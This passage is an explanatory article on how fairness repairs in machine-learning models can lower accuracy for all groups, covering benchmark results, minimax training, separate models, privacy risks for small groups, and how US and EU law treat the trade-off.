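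Fairness methods for image-recognition neural networks can lower accuracy in every group. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested a range of existing methods on CelebA, including oversampling, penalties for unfairness and synthetic images. Averaged over 13 attributes that a model had to recognise, every method lowered accuracy for both men and women compared with ordinary training, usually more for the better-served group. Many still improved fairness scores because the gap between the groups had narrowed.

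Their explanation resembles the reason reweighting has little effect on large networks. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, a fairness rule applied to those images has nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images, where it comes mostly from variance. Anything that makes the network worse overall can shrink this gap, which disappears if the model guesses at random.

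Earlier benchmark results seem to contradict this, since balancing often raised worst-group accuracy by tens of points. The results differ mainly because the groups were defined differently. On those benchmarks, the worst-served group was a combination of label and attribute, such as blond men, for which a spurious cue led to wrong predictions. Zietlow and colleagues compared men with women as a whole. Balancing can reduce the errors a spurious cue causes in a small group without helping the broader group it belongs to.

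#### Accuracy by group and label

In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) applied several repairs to six real datasets and one artificial one. Overall accuracy stayed within 1 to 3 points of its original level, but accuracy for individual combinations of group and label changed by up to 33 points. In their decision-tree results, the largest changes were on the artificial data, in a combination with only about 50 of the 2,500 cases.

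The real data contain substantial shifts too. In a bank marketing dataset, the model predicts which customers will subscribe to a product, and the disadvantaged group is people under 25. The table shows a decision tree's accuracy under four fairness methods:

| Customers | No repair | Synthetic examples | Feature repair | Reweighting | Fairness constraint in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, subscribed | 50% | 33% | 51% | 34% | 41% |
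| Under 25, did not subscribe | 85% | 90% | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| 25 or over, subscribed | 46% | 44% | 45% | 45% | 46% |
| 25 or over, did not subscribe | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Reweighting made the model miss many more of the young customers who subscribed, and hardly affected results for older customers. The model found a slightly larger share of young subscribers than of older ones before the repair, but a much smaller share afterwards. A second set of experiments on the same data gave a similar result, with accuracy on young subscribers falling from 54% to 44%. Ionescu and colleagues' simulations would predict this if young customers subscribe more often than older ones, because these weights push each group's predictions towards the overall rate.

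If a positive prediction brings a benefit, most of the loss here falls on deserving members of the group the repair was meant to help. Others in that group gain, because the model makes fewer positive predictions about young customers who did not subscribe. Group accuracy would show only part of this exchange, and overall accuracy would show almost none of it.

### Avoiding unnecessary losses

#### Minimax training

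Minimax training, such as group DRO, replaces the goal of equal error rates with maximin, which seeks the lowest possible error rate for the worst-served group. Repair C gains nothing under this goal because the minority's error rate stays at 30%. But the goal doesn't protect the majority when missing information limits accuracy for the minority, because a model can score equally well whether the majority's error rate is 5% or almost as high as the minority's. A sensible tie-break is to reduce the next-highest error rate as well, following the max-min rule for dividing resources.

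Zietlow and colleagues tried a method of this kind. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest accuracy on held-out images and creates new training images by blending existing ones from that group. They tested it with four groups, defined by gender and by whether a face had the attribute in question, and averaged the results over 32 attributes:

| Training images | Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
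|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Standard training | 85.65% | 62.16% |
| 10,000 | Synthetic images for the worst group | 84.91% | 64.36% |
| 160,000 | Standard training | 87.37% | 61.74% |
| 160,000 | Synthetic images for the worst group | 85.77% | 68.06% |
| 160,000 | Synthetic images for all groups | 87.27% | 61.84% |

Creating 160,000 images targeted at the worst group raised its accuracy by 6.3 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1.6. Creating images for all groups changed almost nothing. When the only groups were men and women, 10,000 images raised overall accuracy by 0.16 points and worst-group accuracy by 0.25. But the gap in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a developer who judged the method by equal opportunity would have rejected it even though both accuracies improved.

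This works only if accuracy is the target, because a model can achieve a perfect true positive rate in every group by predicting that everyone is positive.

#### Separate models and minimum standards

A developer who is allowed to use group membership can avoid repair B's losses by using the standard model for the majority, with 95% accuracy, and the repaired model for the minority, with 85%. Together they make 855 + 85 = 940 correct predictions, or 94.0%, which is more than under any of the repairs. The minority does as well as under repair B, and nobody in the majority is worse off than under standard training.

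Once separate models are an option, repair B is a form of levelling down, because its only advantage, a gap of 5 points instead of 10, comes entirely from extra mistakes in the majority. Utilitarians and prioritarians should prefer separate models whatever weight they give the minority. Both models learn from data on everyone, which avoids the main problem with training on each group alone. But the developer still needs enough minority test cases to choose the right model, and the law may forbid using group membership in the decision.

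Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a different safeguard, a minimum rate constraint. It requires each group to reach a set level, such as an 80% detection rate, instead of requiring the groups to match. This is close to the sufficientarian standard, and it gives the developer no reason to worsen results for a group that is already above the minimum. It can reduce overall accuracy more than equalising the groups would, because the model has to change decisions that are further from borderline. In cancer screening, that loss may be justified if the additional mistakes are mostly unnecessary scans.

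#### Collecting data

Zietlow and colleagues recommend testing the model on held-out data, collecting more examples from the worst-served group, and repeating this until its error rate is acceptable. The developer then pays for more data instead of reducing the majority's accuracy, although the approach works best where variance causes the errors.

### What accuracy leaves out

#### Some errors do more harm

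In cancer screening, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary scan, while a missed cancer can be fatal. Suppose the 45 extra errors under repair B are all false alarms and the 15 prevented errors are all missed cancers. Repair B then does less harm than standard training if a missed cancer is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, and less harm than repair A if it is more than 7.2 times as bad. These thresholds are the same as the prioritarian weights, but here they reflect how harmful each type of error is, so a utilitarian could choose repair B without giving the minority any priority.

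The relative harm of missed cases and false alarms depends on the disease. A false negative for rabies is so dangerous that doctors may have to treat the patient despite the test result. False alarms do more harm in breast-cancer screening, which has led to unnecessary treatment, including surgery. A model that is equally accurate for two groups can also harm them differently if it mostly misses disease in one and mostly raises false alarms in the other.

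#### Past injustice

Parfit's comparisons assume that nobody deserves to be better off or has a special claim, which may not be true of the people in training data. If hospitals or lenders excluded a group in the past, that may be why its members are scarce in the records, and they could have a claim to repair that doesn't depend only on how accurate the model is for them now.

Such a claim can sometimes justify taking an advantage away from others. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss US colleges that have long spent much more on prestigious men's sports than on women's. Most colleges could not afford to fund every team at that level, so fairer funding may mean cutting the men's budgets. The argument applies to scarce loans, jobs or university places, where one person's gain can require another's loss. It does not support repair C, because diagnosing one patient accurately does not require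 diagnosing another less accurately.

#### The burden of collecting data

Collecting more data from a small group brings its members risks as well as benefits. One risk is a membership inference attack, in which someone uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data come from a clinic for one disease, learning that a person's record was included may be enough to reveal their diagnosis.

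Suleymanov and colleagues found that the smallest combinations of group and label were the most exposed, whichever fairness method they used. Under simplifying assumptions, they showed that one record's effect on the model's output is proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples in the group. A record in a group of 50 would then have about 20 times the effect of one in a group of 1,000. Recruiting more people from a group should lower the risk to each member, which is highest for the first to contribute.

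Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise during training, so that no single record has much influence. It reduced the risk in most of the tests but could greatly reduce accuracy. On the bank data, it lowered a random forest's accuracy on customers who subscribed by about 40 points for those under 25 and 35 points for the rest. In another case of levelling down, some fairness scores improved because accuracy had fallen for everyone.

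### How the law treats the cost

#### Less discriminatory alternatives in the United States

US discrimination law does not set a maximum loss of accuracy for making a model fairer. In disparate-impact employment cases, workers first show that a practice has much worse results for one group. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The workers can still win if the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less disparate impact.

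The measured effect on accuracy matters at this last stage. An employer would struggle to reject a repair like A, which narrows the gap and results in one fewer mistake per 1,000 people. With repair B, the employer could argue that a model with 40% more errors does not serve the same purpose. A court would also have to consider selection rates, since disparate impact concerns who gets the job as well as how accurate the predictions are.

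Federal enforcement of these rules has shrunk. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, in line with other agencies (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed or narrowed three protections in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the change on 29 October 2026, according to a press release from an organisation representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such lawsuit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

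Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims even if an agency decides not to enforce the law, because Congress wrote those claims into the employment statute. For lenders, the pressure to search for less discriminatory models now depends more on the courts and the states.

US courts have also repeatedly accepted levelling down as a remedy, as in the swimming-pool case. Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute this to a focus on formal equality, which means treating people alike, whether well or badly. They describe EU law as more complex because it gives more weight to people's actual opportunities.

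#### Data governance in the European Union

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act directly regulates the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, including of the people the system is intended to be used on. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take appropriate steps to prevent or reduce them.

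Most developers do not have to comply with the EU AI Act's data governance duties yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the duties unchanged (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The Act will take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Raposo, a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that the EU has only gained time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

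Article 10 requires representative data but does not require groups of equal size. A training set that matches the target population could meet this requirement with a 10% minority, even if equal shares would make the model much more accurate for that minority. The developer may then have to repair the data further to meet the duty to reduce bias. Article 10 does not specify how much overall accuracy a developer should give up for this repair, and a separate article requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate.
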